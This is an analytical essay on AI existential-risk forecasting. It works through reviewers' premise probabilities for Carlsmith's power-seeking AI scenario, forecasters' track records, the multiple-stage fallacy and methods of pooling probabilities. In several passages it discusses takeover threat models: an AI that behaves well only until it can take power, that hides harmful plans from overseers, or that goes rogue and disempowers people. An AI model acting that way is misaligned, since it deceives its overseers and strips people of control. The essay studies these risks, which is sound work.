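Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have published many checkable forecasts about AI and later graded them. Their scenario *AI 2027* included numerical predictions for 2025. By these measures, AI advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which the two wrote for their own organisation, the AI Futures Project.

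Later in 2026 they made the opposite mistake. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that better modelling had made them somewhat more confident. In November, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

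Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their August model had given this a chance of less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, which favoured the fastest progress. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median date had been about 2030, according to a statement quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

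The August forecast may have been better than it looks. METR considered any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 plausible, and at the bottom of that range AI's contribution would be well below 1.7. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful before the report was made public, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised, having expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

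Kokotajlo and Lifland have been wrong in both directions, so their record gives a reader no reason to shift their dates consistently earlier or later. It does suggest treating a wide range of dates as plausible. They deserve some credit for making forecasts precise enough to be proven wrong and for publishing their errors. Their record doesn't show whether Kokotajlo's 65% or Lifland's 30% for Carlsmith's scenario was reasonable.

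Another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, shows how separate the pace of AI can be from its danger. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. In mid-2026, an outsider graded eight of its major predictions in *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong.

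Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo have both forecast very fast progress, but Aschenbrenner gave Carlsmith's catastrophe scenario a probability of 0.5%, while Kokotajlo's odds were about 370 times higher. If AGI arrives in 2027, both men will have been right to expect it early, but that won't help a reader decide whose estimate of catastrophe to trust.

A count of hits and misses is harder to interpret than a record of probabilities and outcomes. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That hit rate would be impressive if each prediction had originally seemed to have a one-in-five chance, and poor if each had seemed nearly certain. A reader who wants to check a forecaster's calibration needs to know how confident they were in each prediction.

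### Applying a record to one premise

A forecaster's record should affect how much weight a reader gives their opinion only on the premise that the record bears on. Of Carlsmith's premises, benchmark scores and time horizons bear only on the one about timelines, and only on part of it, because it also covers skills such as strategy and persuasion.

Suppose one group gives the timelines premise 90% and another gives it 60%, and the reader thinks the other five premises have a joint probability of 10%. If the reader trusts the groups equally and averages their answers, the timelines premise gets 75% and the whole scenario 7.5%. If the first group turns out to have the better record on AI progress, by the ratio of 2.8 to 1 calculated above, its answer gets 74% of the weight, the timelines premise rises to 82%, and the scenario rises to 8.2%. Using the inflated ratio of 65 to 1 would raise the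 scenario only to 9.0%, so even a serious mistake about the strength of a record has a limited effect on the estimate as long as the record affects only one premise.

Applying the same record to final probabilities changes the estimate much more. The tournament medians for extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, which gives a simple average of 1.7%. Weighting the groups 65 to 1 gives 3.0%, almost the same as the experts' median. The reader would then be adopting the experts' views on whether people can control AI, and on whether losing control would kill everyone, because the experts predicted test scores more accurately.

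Correcting for the superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress makes little difference to the probability they give Carlsmith's scenario. Those who reviewed his report already gave the timelines premise an 80% probability. Raising that to 100% would lift their overall estimate from 1% to only 1.25%, so most of their scepticism must come from the later premises.

Faster progress leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe, which is a good reason to reconsider the alignment premise. But that reason applies equally to everyone's estimate, and it doesn't make the people who predicted the MATH scores better judges of how hard alignment is.

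### Events with no precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that forecasting skill may not carry over to AI risk applies even to a record of forecasts about AI. Someone could predict AI benchmarks perfectly for 20 years and still have no idea whether AI systems would take power from people.

A forecasting record on catastrophes themselves would build up too slowly to help. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance in each decade and another gives it 1%. A decade without one favours the second forecaster by a ratio of 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1. At that rate, it would take about 240 years without a catastrophe to favour the second forecaster by 10 to 1. If the catastrophe is extinction, the record could only ever count against the first forecaster, because nobody would survive to record that it happened.

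Questions about earlier steps towards the outcome can be a better test, especially if people on both sides choose them in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people in two groups, a worried group who gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance and a sceptical group who gave it 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions with answers by 2030 that would most change their beliefs about the risk. Accurate forecasts on these questions are more relevant than accurate forecasts of MATH scores, because the participants have said beforehand that the answers bear on their disagreement.

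A few of the 2022 tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% probability and the superforecasters 1%. If he affirms it, the result will favour the experts' view of AI timelines by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 / 0.91).

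The objection is strongest for Carlsmith's disempowerment premise. Short-run questions can test predictions about how quickly AI improves and, to some extent, whether it behaves as its developers intend, but they can't test predictions about whether a loss of control would be permanent. For that premise, a reader has to judge the forecasters' reasons rather than their records.

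## Finding the premises on which the researchers differ

David Wallace and the software engineer listed as Anonymous 1 both gave Carlsmith's scenario a probability of 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that it would be possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI system by 2070. If it was, and the systems proved hard to align, he gave a 95% chance that they would cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Anonymous 1 gave 90% to the first claim and 10% to the second. Rapid AI progress should therefore raise Wallace's estimate a lot and Anonymous 1's hardly at all, a difference that their overall probabilities don't show.

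The table gives the probability that each reviewer assigned to each of Carlsmith's six premises. The last column multiplies them together.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | none given | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – |
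| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 1.7% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% |
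| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 21 superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% |

Wallace multiplies probabilities for only five premises. Soares picked his six numbers quickly to check a point about method, and his headline figure of over 77% comes from a chain of three premises.

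Thorstad's overall probability, 0.00002%, is 20,000 times lower than Garfinkel's, almost entirely because of two answers, 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. If he had given Carlsmith's 40% for both, the result would be 0.7%, higher than Garfinkel's. A reader deciding whether to take 0.00002% seriously can therefore concentrate on those two answers. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges the main support for the first, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal an AI might have.

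### Kokotajlo and Garfinkel

Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 43.5% and Garfinkel's to about 0.4%, a factor of about 107. That factor is the product of the six ratios between their answers, so the logarithms of the ratios add up to the logarithm of 107. Each premise's share of the gap is therefore

share = log(Kokotajlo's answer / Garfinkel's answer) / log(107).

For alignment difficulty, the ratio is 75/15, or 5, and the share is 0.70 / 2.03, or about 34%. The calculation uses probabilities rather than odds because odds don't multiply along a chain of premises.

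| Premise | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 15% | 5.0 | 34% |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 25% |
| Timelines | 77% | 30% | 2.6 | 20% |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 13% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 1.3 | 6% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 3% |

If the two men swapped their answers on the first two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and kept the other four, the order of their estimates would reverse, with Garfinkel at 6.4% and Kokotajlo at 2.8%. A reader with limited time should study their reasons on those two premises and can ignore the one on incentives.

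Garfinkel called the difficulty of alignment the most important point of disagreement when he answered *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form Open Philanthropy sent to reviewers. He doubts Carlsmith's claim that an AI with faulty objectives will tend to seek power. He imagines developers who use human feedback to train an AI to avoid violence and doors marked "FIRE EXIT". The training environment has only one such door, so the AI learns to avoid that door but not fire exits in general. In a new building, it walks through fire exits but still never hurts anyone.

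He also thinks the comparison with human evolution is misleading. Violence often helped our ancestors to pass on their genes, whereas developers would almost never reward an AI for murder. He argues that to end up with an AI that is good at conquering the world, people would have to keep rewarding worse and worse behaviour, including clumsy early attempts that anyone could see. He isn't sure whether killing everyone is a natural way for an AI to fail, as crashing is for a plane, or an unnatural one, as exploding would be for a pair of trousers.

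Carlsmith replied on the form that he isn't very worried about people rewarding visibly bad behaviour, but is worried that they will reward good behaviour from an AI that behaves well only until it can take power. Garfinkel's argument about clumsy early attempts is much weaker against this worry, and Garfinkel accepts that an AI that plans could work out a harmful strategy internally without anyone noticing.

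Kokotajlo thinks alignment is likely to be difficult, and a later online exchange with Garfinkel shows part of why they disagree. Kokotajlo suggested that a neural network would eventually learn to plan by itself if developers made it big enough and trained it for long enough, because planning would be the simplest way to score well. Garfinkel thought a simple network could do this only with a huge number of layers, if at all. He had said on the form that the evidence that would matter most to him was models performing dramatically better when they have more time to think. Companies have sold such models since 2024. This should move a reader who shared Garfinkel's doubts only part of the way towards Kokotajlo's view, because developers deliberately trained these models to reason at length, while Garfinkel was asking whether planning would appear without developers intending it.

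The **disempowerment** premise is that if AI systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage, people will then lose power for good. Kokotajlo thinks most optimism depends on warning shots, which are smaller disasters that alert people in time. He sees many ways that useful warnings could fail to appear, and he expects a poor response if they do appear.

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, makes the same case in more detail. He thinks few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so there may be no warning. He also points out that the coronavirus pandemic did $10 trillion of damage, and he predicts it won't even lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he expects a much stronger reaction to an AI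 that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people. He thinks countries might then ban AI research and threaten to bomb each other's computing centres.

Garfinkel's 30% has less to do with confidence in governments. He found Carlsmith's discussion reasonably persuasive but had trouble picturing how humanity could permanently lose power by accident, other than by everyone dying. He wasn't sure whether to imagine a single disaster or a slow loss of influence over many years, or which cases would count. Some of the 25% share may therefore reflect a vague definition rather than a disagreement about what will happen.

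The review by Aschenbrenner (2021) in *Alignment report reviewer questions* gives a better positive reason for a low answer. Aschenbrenner, who put the probability of disempowerment at 20%, argues that society already contains powerful agents with bad aims and that competition keeps them in check. In his view, other AI systems would help people fight a rogue one, and a navy could stop shipments of the chips it needs. Carlsmith replies that humans compete with each other too, and chimpanzees have still lost control of their future to humans as a whole. If nobody knows how to align advanced AI, the systems meant to defend people will also be misaligned.

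Aschenbrenner also thought that catastrophe depended on either many AI systems deceiving people in the same way for a long time, or "foom", a sudden explosion in one system's abilities. He said that research showing either is likely could substantially raise his estimate. These are cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's credence in the disputed outcome, so a reader can watch for news about them.

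The shares depend on how Carlsmith divided the argument. Garfinkel found it hard to judge high-impact failures and disempowerment separately, and would rather have estimated the probability of permanent disempowerment directly. Combining the two premises gives them a share of 37%, slightly more than alignment difficulty has. The gap between two people's answers to a premise can help a reader decide which premise to examine, but it doesn't show who has the better reasons.

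### Where the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith

The superforecasters who reviewed the report in 2023 gave the scenario 1%, against Carlsmith's original 5%, even though they were more worried than he was about the first three premises. These are that people will be able to build such systems, will have strong incentives to do so, and will find them hard to align. The superforecasters' answers multiply to a 42% chance that all three hold, and Carlsmith's to 21%.

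The last three premises account for the whole difference. If the first three hold, Carlsmith's answers imply a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe and the superforecasters' imply 0.5%, about 50 times lower. The largest gap is on disempowerment, to which the superforecasters gave 5% and Carlsmith gave 40%. The superforecasters also gave only 40% to the claim that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith thought almost certain.

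The superforecasters thought alignment would more likely than not be difficult, so anyone who cites their 1% as evidence that AI will be easy to align has misread it. Their optimism comes from what they expect to happen after dangerous systems are in use.

Their six medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their headline figure. The gap can arise without a mistake. Suppose three people judge two premises. The first answers 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 10% for both. The median for each premise is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But the three people's products are 9%, 9% and 1%, and the median of those is 9%. A reader should work with individual forecasters' chains where possible, and treat the product of a group's medians as a rough guide to where the group is doubtful.

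### The multiple-stage fallacy

Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 43.5%, but he gave the scenario 65%. One of his reasons was that multiplying probabilities along a long chain of premises tends to give too low a result, an error Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy.

The standard example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, according to Gizmodo. Silver had listed "six stages of doom" that Trump would have to survive, and a 50% chance of surviving each one would give just under 2% overall. Trump won the nomination, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver later admitted he had basically got the race wrong.

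By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. A 50% chance of passing each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance overall, but prediction markets gave him 75%. A candidate who has survived four difficult stages is probably stronger than most people thought, and so is more likely to survive the next. The probabilities for later stages should allow for this from the start, but it is hard to imagine in advance how much a series of surprises would change one's mind. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky as putting this problem first.

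Yudkowsky adds that people forget an outcome can come about without every listed stage, and that they tend to give a middling probability to any stage they are asked about. Soares calculated how the second tendency would affect Carlsmith's argument. Someone who answers around 50% to each of n premises gets about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method. Soares's own estimate fell from 77% with three premises to 69% with six.

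He suggests also reversing the argument by listing what humanity needs to survive. Suppose it needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that takes alignment seriously. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival, so cautious-sounding estimates now produce a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. If it had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one was missing, for example, its overall chance would be about 46%.

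Lifland has a related complaint, that Carlsmith's premises focus on how an AI system might take over, whereas players of a strategy board game look for a position that would make them safe. For AI, that means a position in which no developer anywhere will release a system that takes power. A reader who pictures one company and one system may miss how hard this is to achieve. If each of 20 developers independently had a 5% chance of releasing such a system, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Lifland thinks very high premise probabilities may therefore be right, although people avoid them for fear of seeming overconfident. He put the risk from Carlsmith's six steps at 30%, and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%.

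The main reply is that some outcomes do need every step. Carlsmith's example is a person winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone who estimated the probability of that in one go would probably put it too high. In the 2021 discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argued that almost any AI takeover would involve his last three premises. The most likely exceptions were cases in which incentives were weak or alignment was easy but people failed anyway, and he didn't think these made up more than about half of the risk. If he is right, leaving them out cuts the estimate by about half at most.

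A forecaster in the same discussion said that good forecasters often break questions down into steps, because people tend to overestimate the chance that a worrying event will lead to a disaster. But the longest chain this forecaster remembered using had four steps, not six.

A newer dispute shows that the error can make a risk estimate too low or too high. A blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached a 2.6% risk by multiplying five stages, and defended the method by pointing out that people also go wrong when they fail to multiply. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, objected that the blogger had taken a detached "outside view" of each stage instead of imagining a world in which the earlier ones had happened. He compared this with giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years simply because 99% sounds reasonable, which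 implies a 63% chance of catastrophe. Harms meant this as a criticism of the blogger's low estimate, but the long chain in his example makes the risk too high. Multiplying many steps lowers the probability of the outcome that needs all of them, which was catastrophe in the blogger's estimate and survival in Harms's example.

Garfinkel was surprised that his answers implied only 0.4%. He would have guessed closer to a couple of percent, and thought the long chain of premises might have lowered the number. Raising all six of his answers by ten percentage points gives 1.8%, so a modest error on each premise is enough to explain the difference. The product of Kokotajlo's answers would still be 24 times higher, so errors of that size aren't enough to explain their disagreement.

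Readers can run the same check on themselves by estimating the whole scenario directly, then premise by premise, and comparing the two results. If the results are far apart, they can ask which premise would have to change to bring them together, and whether there is a good reason to change it.

### Bringing old answers up to date

With premise probabilities, a reader can also replace one outdated answer and keep the rest. Wallace, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel gave the timelines premise 10%, 25% and 30%. AI has advanced so much since then that these answers look far too low. As an illustration, the table replaces them with 95% and keeps every other answer unchanged.

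| Reviewer | Original timelines answer | Original product | Product with 95% for timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 10% | 1.7% | 16% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Lifland | 65% | 30% | 44% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 43.5% | 54% |

Wallace moves from the sceptical end of the list to above Levinstein. Garfinkel's and Aschenbrenner's estimates remain low because most of their doubts concern later steps. The gap between Kokotajlo and Garfinkel shrinks from a factor of 107 to a factor of 42, and alignment difficulty now accounts for 43% of it.

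The new products are the reader's reconstructions and shouldn't be taken as the reviewers' opinions. Aschenbrenner is the only one of the three sceptics whose later writing clearly supports the change. In the summer of 2021 he gave a 25% probability to such systems by 2070, and in an essay three years later he predicted AGI by 2027. But the essay doesn't show what probabilities he would now give the other five premises.

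Those answers might well have changed too, because each depends on how the earlier premises came true. Wallace gave alignment difficulty 30% partly because he doubted that people would teach AI systems their goals with anything as crude as training data. He also suspected that anyone who could build such systems would have to understand their motivations. Training data turned out to be central to the most capable systems, so the progress that raises his timelines answer also weakens his reason for optimism about alignment. If his answer on alignment difficulty doubled to 60%, the product of his answers would be 32%. A reader who thinks today's systems have responded well to human feedback might instead halve it to 15%, which gives 8%.

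Earlier arrival also leaves less time to prepare. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. An estimate that averages over arrival dates from the 2020s to the 2060s may be too optimistic for someone who expects AGI within a few years. A reader who substitutes an earlier date should therefore also reconsider the later premises with that date in mind.

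### A revision that comes with reasons

A forecaster's own revision is a better guide to their premises than a reconstruction, especially when it shows which input changed. In August 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI Futures Project revised how it forecasts an "automated coder", an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human programmers. The project had relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need. The forecasters now give most weight to coding uplift, how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

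In the simplest version of the model, the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift is u today and has to reach A, and the quantity u − 1 doubles every d months, the wait in months is

d × log₂((A − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. Reaching the target takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The full model includes other effects, such as AI speeding up its own development, but the simple one is enough to show how much a disagreement over an input changes the date. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible uplift, based on a study by METR. Someone who believes that figure and accepts the other two inputs would get a date of about April 2030.

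The explanation also shows that one input already combines several people's opinions. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually capable model. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. With 3.5 months, the simple model gives November 2027. A reader who counts Lifland's and Greenblatt's forecasts separately should prefer that date for Kokotajlo, because using the later one would count their opinions twice.

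The forecasters also changed the question, clarifying that their dates now assume development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. Their earlier documents had implied the opposite, although some of the forecasters had assumed no slowdown all along. Anyone who compared only the old and new dates could mistake the effect of the new definition for a change in the forecasters' views.

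They also disclosed how much judgement they added. Their colleague Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% to allow for things the model leaves out. Lifland said he had seen results from the simple model before choosing his inputs for uplift, so his agreement with it is weaker evidence than it looks.

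## Combining the numbers into one

A reader who can't settle every disagreement about the premises may still want one probability to stand for the whole group. Statisticians get one by pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities by a fixed rule. Three common rules give very different results for the twelve reviewers' overall probabilities. The table counts Soares's "above 77%" as 77% and Anonymous 2's "below 0.001%" as 0.001%.

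| Rule | All twelve | Without the highest and the lowest | Without the two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.75% | 2.75% | 6.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 16.8% | 12.4% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 2.2% | 7.4% |

The two inexact answers make little difference to either average. If Soares meant 90%, the arithmetic mean would be 17.9% and the geometric mean of odds would be 1.4%. If Anonymous 2 meant 0.0001%, the arithmetic mean would stay at 16.8% and the geometric mean of odds would be 1.1%.

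### The median

A list of twelve has two middle numbers, here 2% and 3.5%, and by convention the median is the point halfway between them, 2.75%.

The other ten numbers affect the median only by being above or below it. Thorstad could have said 1% instead of 0.00002%, or Soares 99.9% instead of 77%, and the median would still be 2.75%. The median is therefore a good choice when some answers may be slips, misreadings or exaggerations. It relies on people's estimates being too high about as often as too low, but a few can be far off.

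The median's disadvantage is that someone with excellent evidence for an extreme answer has no more influence than someone slightly above or below the middle. The median can also jump when a group has two camps. If five people say 1% and six say 60%, the median is 60%, but it falls to 1% if one person switches from 60% to 1%.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The twelve percentages add up to about 201, and a twelfth of that is 16.8%.

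To find the geometric mean of odds, a reader converts each probability to log-odds, averages those, and converts the result back. The reviewers' log-odds add up to −22.66, so the average is −1.89, which means odds of about 1 to 77, or 1.3%. With o₁, o₂ and so on for the individual odds, the rule is

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

Taking the geometric mean of probabilities instead of odds would be a mistake, because the results may not add up to 100%. If two people give an outcome probabilities of 1% and 99%, the geometric mean is about 10%. They give 99% and 1% to the outcome not happening, so that geometric mean is also about 10%, and the two pooled probabilities add up to about 20%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 50% for each.

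The highest numbers largely determine the arithmetic mean of a list like this one. Kokotajlo's 65% and Soares's 77% make up 71% of the total, and if the other ten reviewers had all said 0%, the mean would still be 11.8%. Differences among the low numbers hardly affect it. If Thorstad had said 0.1%, which is 5,000 times his actual estimate, the mean would still round to 16.8%.

The lowest numbers have the most influence on the geometric mean of odds, because log-odds fall without limit as a probability approaches zero. Thorstad and Anonymous 2 account for −11.7 of the total log-odds of −22.66, just over half. If both had said 0.4%, like Garfinkel, the result would be 4.6% instead of 1.3%. Numbers very close to 100%, such as 99.99998%, would pull the result up just as strongly, but nobody on the list gave one.

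The better average depends on why the forecasters disagree. The online post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a listener who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and is inclined to trust experts but doesn't know which of these two to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the listener would adopt the reliable expert's probability on learning which expert that was, and thinks each equally likely to be the reliable one, the ordinary rules of probability give exactly 5.5%.

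The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if each forecaster's log-odds are the right answer plus a separate error, because some of the errors then cancel. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, find this assumption hard to believe because it implies that all the forecasters are trying to apply the same procedure to the same data and making many small mistakes. Carlsmith's reviewers had at least read the same report, but a gap of seven units of log-odds is too large to count as a small mistake.

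Another argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives weight to a very low estimate from someone well informed. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10%, while an insider with access to private information says 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it stays there if the insider says 1 in 10,000 instead. The geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. This is a good reason to use it when the people with extreme numbers are likely to be the best informed, but none of the twelve reviewers had inside information about what AI will do by 2070.

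Supporters of the geometric mean of odds also point out that it gives the same result whether a reader pools the researchers' probabilities and then applies new evidence, or pools them after the researchers have revised them for that evidence. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Suppose two researchers put the probability of a catastrophe at 1% and 20%, and both then learn something that is four times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The geometric mean of odds gives 16.7% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 31.9% if the reader pools first and 26.9% if the researchers revise first.

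The mismatch disappears if the reader also gives more weight to whichever researcher was less surprised by the evidence. Suppose the evidence had a probability of 0.4 if a catastrophe was coming and 0.1 if it wasn't. The researcher at 20% should have given that evidence a 16% chance, and the researcher at 1% should have given it 10.3%. Weighting their updated estimates in proportion to those chances gives 31.9%, the same as averaging first and then updating. The argument therefore counts against keeping equal weights after new evidence comes in, and a reader who is unsure which expert to trust shouldn't do that anyway.

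In tests on questions with known answers, the geometric mean of odds has been slightly more accurate than the median or the arithmetic mean. In 2014, Satopää and several colleagues found that it beat both on about 1,300 people's forecasts for 69 geopolitical questions. A later comparison used 847 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and the Brier score, a measure of error on which lower is better. With more weight on recent forecasts, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the arithmetic mean 0.122. With equal weights, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130, so the choice of weights mattered more than the choice of rule.

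Such tests can't settle which rule to use for Carlsmith's twelve reviewers. When all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the two averages usually differ by no more than three percentage points, so testing them on ordinary questions shows little about which is better. For these reviewers the averages differ by more than 15 points, because some of the probabilities are so extreme that no practical set of past questions could show whether they are accurate.

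### Zeros and trimming

A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, even if the other eleven people say 99%, because the method multiplies the odds together. People who type "0" in a survey usually mean "very unlikely", so an analyst has to replace the zero with a small number, and the choice of number affects the result. If Thorstad had said 0%, replacing it with 1% would give a pooled estimate of 3.1%, while replacing it with one in a billion would give 0.8%. The median and the arithmetic mean don't have this problem.

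Readers argued about whether to take Thorstad's number seriously in the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. One laughed at it and recommended that people practise calibration, the skill of matching stated probabilities to how often things happen. Another reader replied that very low probabilities are fine in principle, since anyone who divides 100% among millions of distinct possibilities has to give most of them almost nothing.

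That is true of lottery tickets, but Carlsmith's scenario is a broad class of futures rather than one outcome among millions. His method also multiplies the probabilities of its premises, so even someone equally likely to be overconfident in either direction will distort the product much more with a probability that is too low. Raising one premise from 50% to 100% can only double the product, whereas lowering it from 50% to 0.1% divides the product by 500. Thorstad may still be right, but the last few zeros of his estimate should have little effect on a pooled number.

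One way to limit that influence is trimming, or dropping the same number of answers from each end before averaging. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, left out the highest and lowest of seven forecasts in a study of nuclear risk. Without Thorstad and Soares, the geometric mean of odds for the remaining ten reviewers is 2.2% and the arithmetic mean is 12.4%. Dropping two from each end gives 3.3% and 7.4%. The two averages get closer because trimming removes the answers that separate them. Trimming until only the middle is left gives the median.

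A reader who trims the list assumes that the most extreme answers are more likely to be mistakes than discoveries. Trimming is fair only if the reader decides how many answers to drop before seeing the effect, and drops as many from the top as from the bottom. Removing only the two lowest numbers raises the geometric mean of odds from 1.3% to 7.4%, so a reader who does that needs a reason that would also apply to a high answer. Anonymous 2 may have misread the catastrophe premise, which would be such a reason for dropping that answer. Thinking an answer absurdly low is not enough, because someone else may find Soares's answer absurdly high.

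### Extremizing

All the rules so far give a result between the lowest and the highest number, which can be too cautious when people have different evidence. If ten witnesses each have a separate reason to think a suspect is probably guilty, their reasons together justify more confidence than any witness has alone. Extremizing allows for this by moving the pooled probability further from the starting probability, which everyone held before seeing any evidence.

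The right amount depends on how much the evidence overlaps. Suppose two experts both start at 1/2 and both now report 2/3. The best combined answer could be any of three numbers:

| What the experts saw | Combined answer |
|---|---|
| The same evidence | 2/3 |
| One flip each of a coin with an unknown bias | 3/4 |
| Separate signals that are independent given the outcome | 4/5 |

Satopää and colleagues use a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin to illustrate how two experts' estimates of 2/3 can combine to either 2/3 or 4/5. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. The two-headed coin is twice as likely as the fair one to land heads (a likelihood ratio of 2), so an expert who sees the flip should give 2/3 to the coin being two-headed. If both experts saw the same flip, they share one piece of evidence, and the combined answer is also 2/3. If they saw different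 flips of the same coin, both landing heads, the odds double twice, from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 4/5.

The answer of 3/4 comes from a formula in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019). Here the coin could have any bias, all equally likely, and the experts predict its next flip. Someone should say 2/3 after seeing one head and 3/4 after seeing two. Two heads are weaker evidence than in the basket example because both flips bear on the coin's bias, and even a coin biased towards heads can land tails next time. Seeing two heads is three times, not four times, as probable if the next flip will be heads as if it will be tails.

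Both experts report 2/3 in each of these cases, so a reader has to know, or guess, how they reached that number to tell the cases apart.

The adjustment is simple on the log-odds scale. If s is the starting log-odds and m is the average of the experts' log-odds, then

pooled log-odds = s + a × (m − s).

When everyone has the same evidence, a is 1 and the result is the geometric mean of odds. When n people have evidence that is independent given the outcome, a equals n. In the example of the coin with unknown bias, a is about 1.6. Lichtendahl and colleagues explain that each expert's forecast already includes the starting probability, so a plain average gives that probability too much weight when the rest of the experts' evidence differs. But evidence that all the experts share can reduce the adjustment, and sometimes the best pooled forecast is less extreme than the average.

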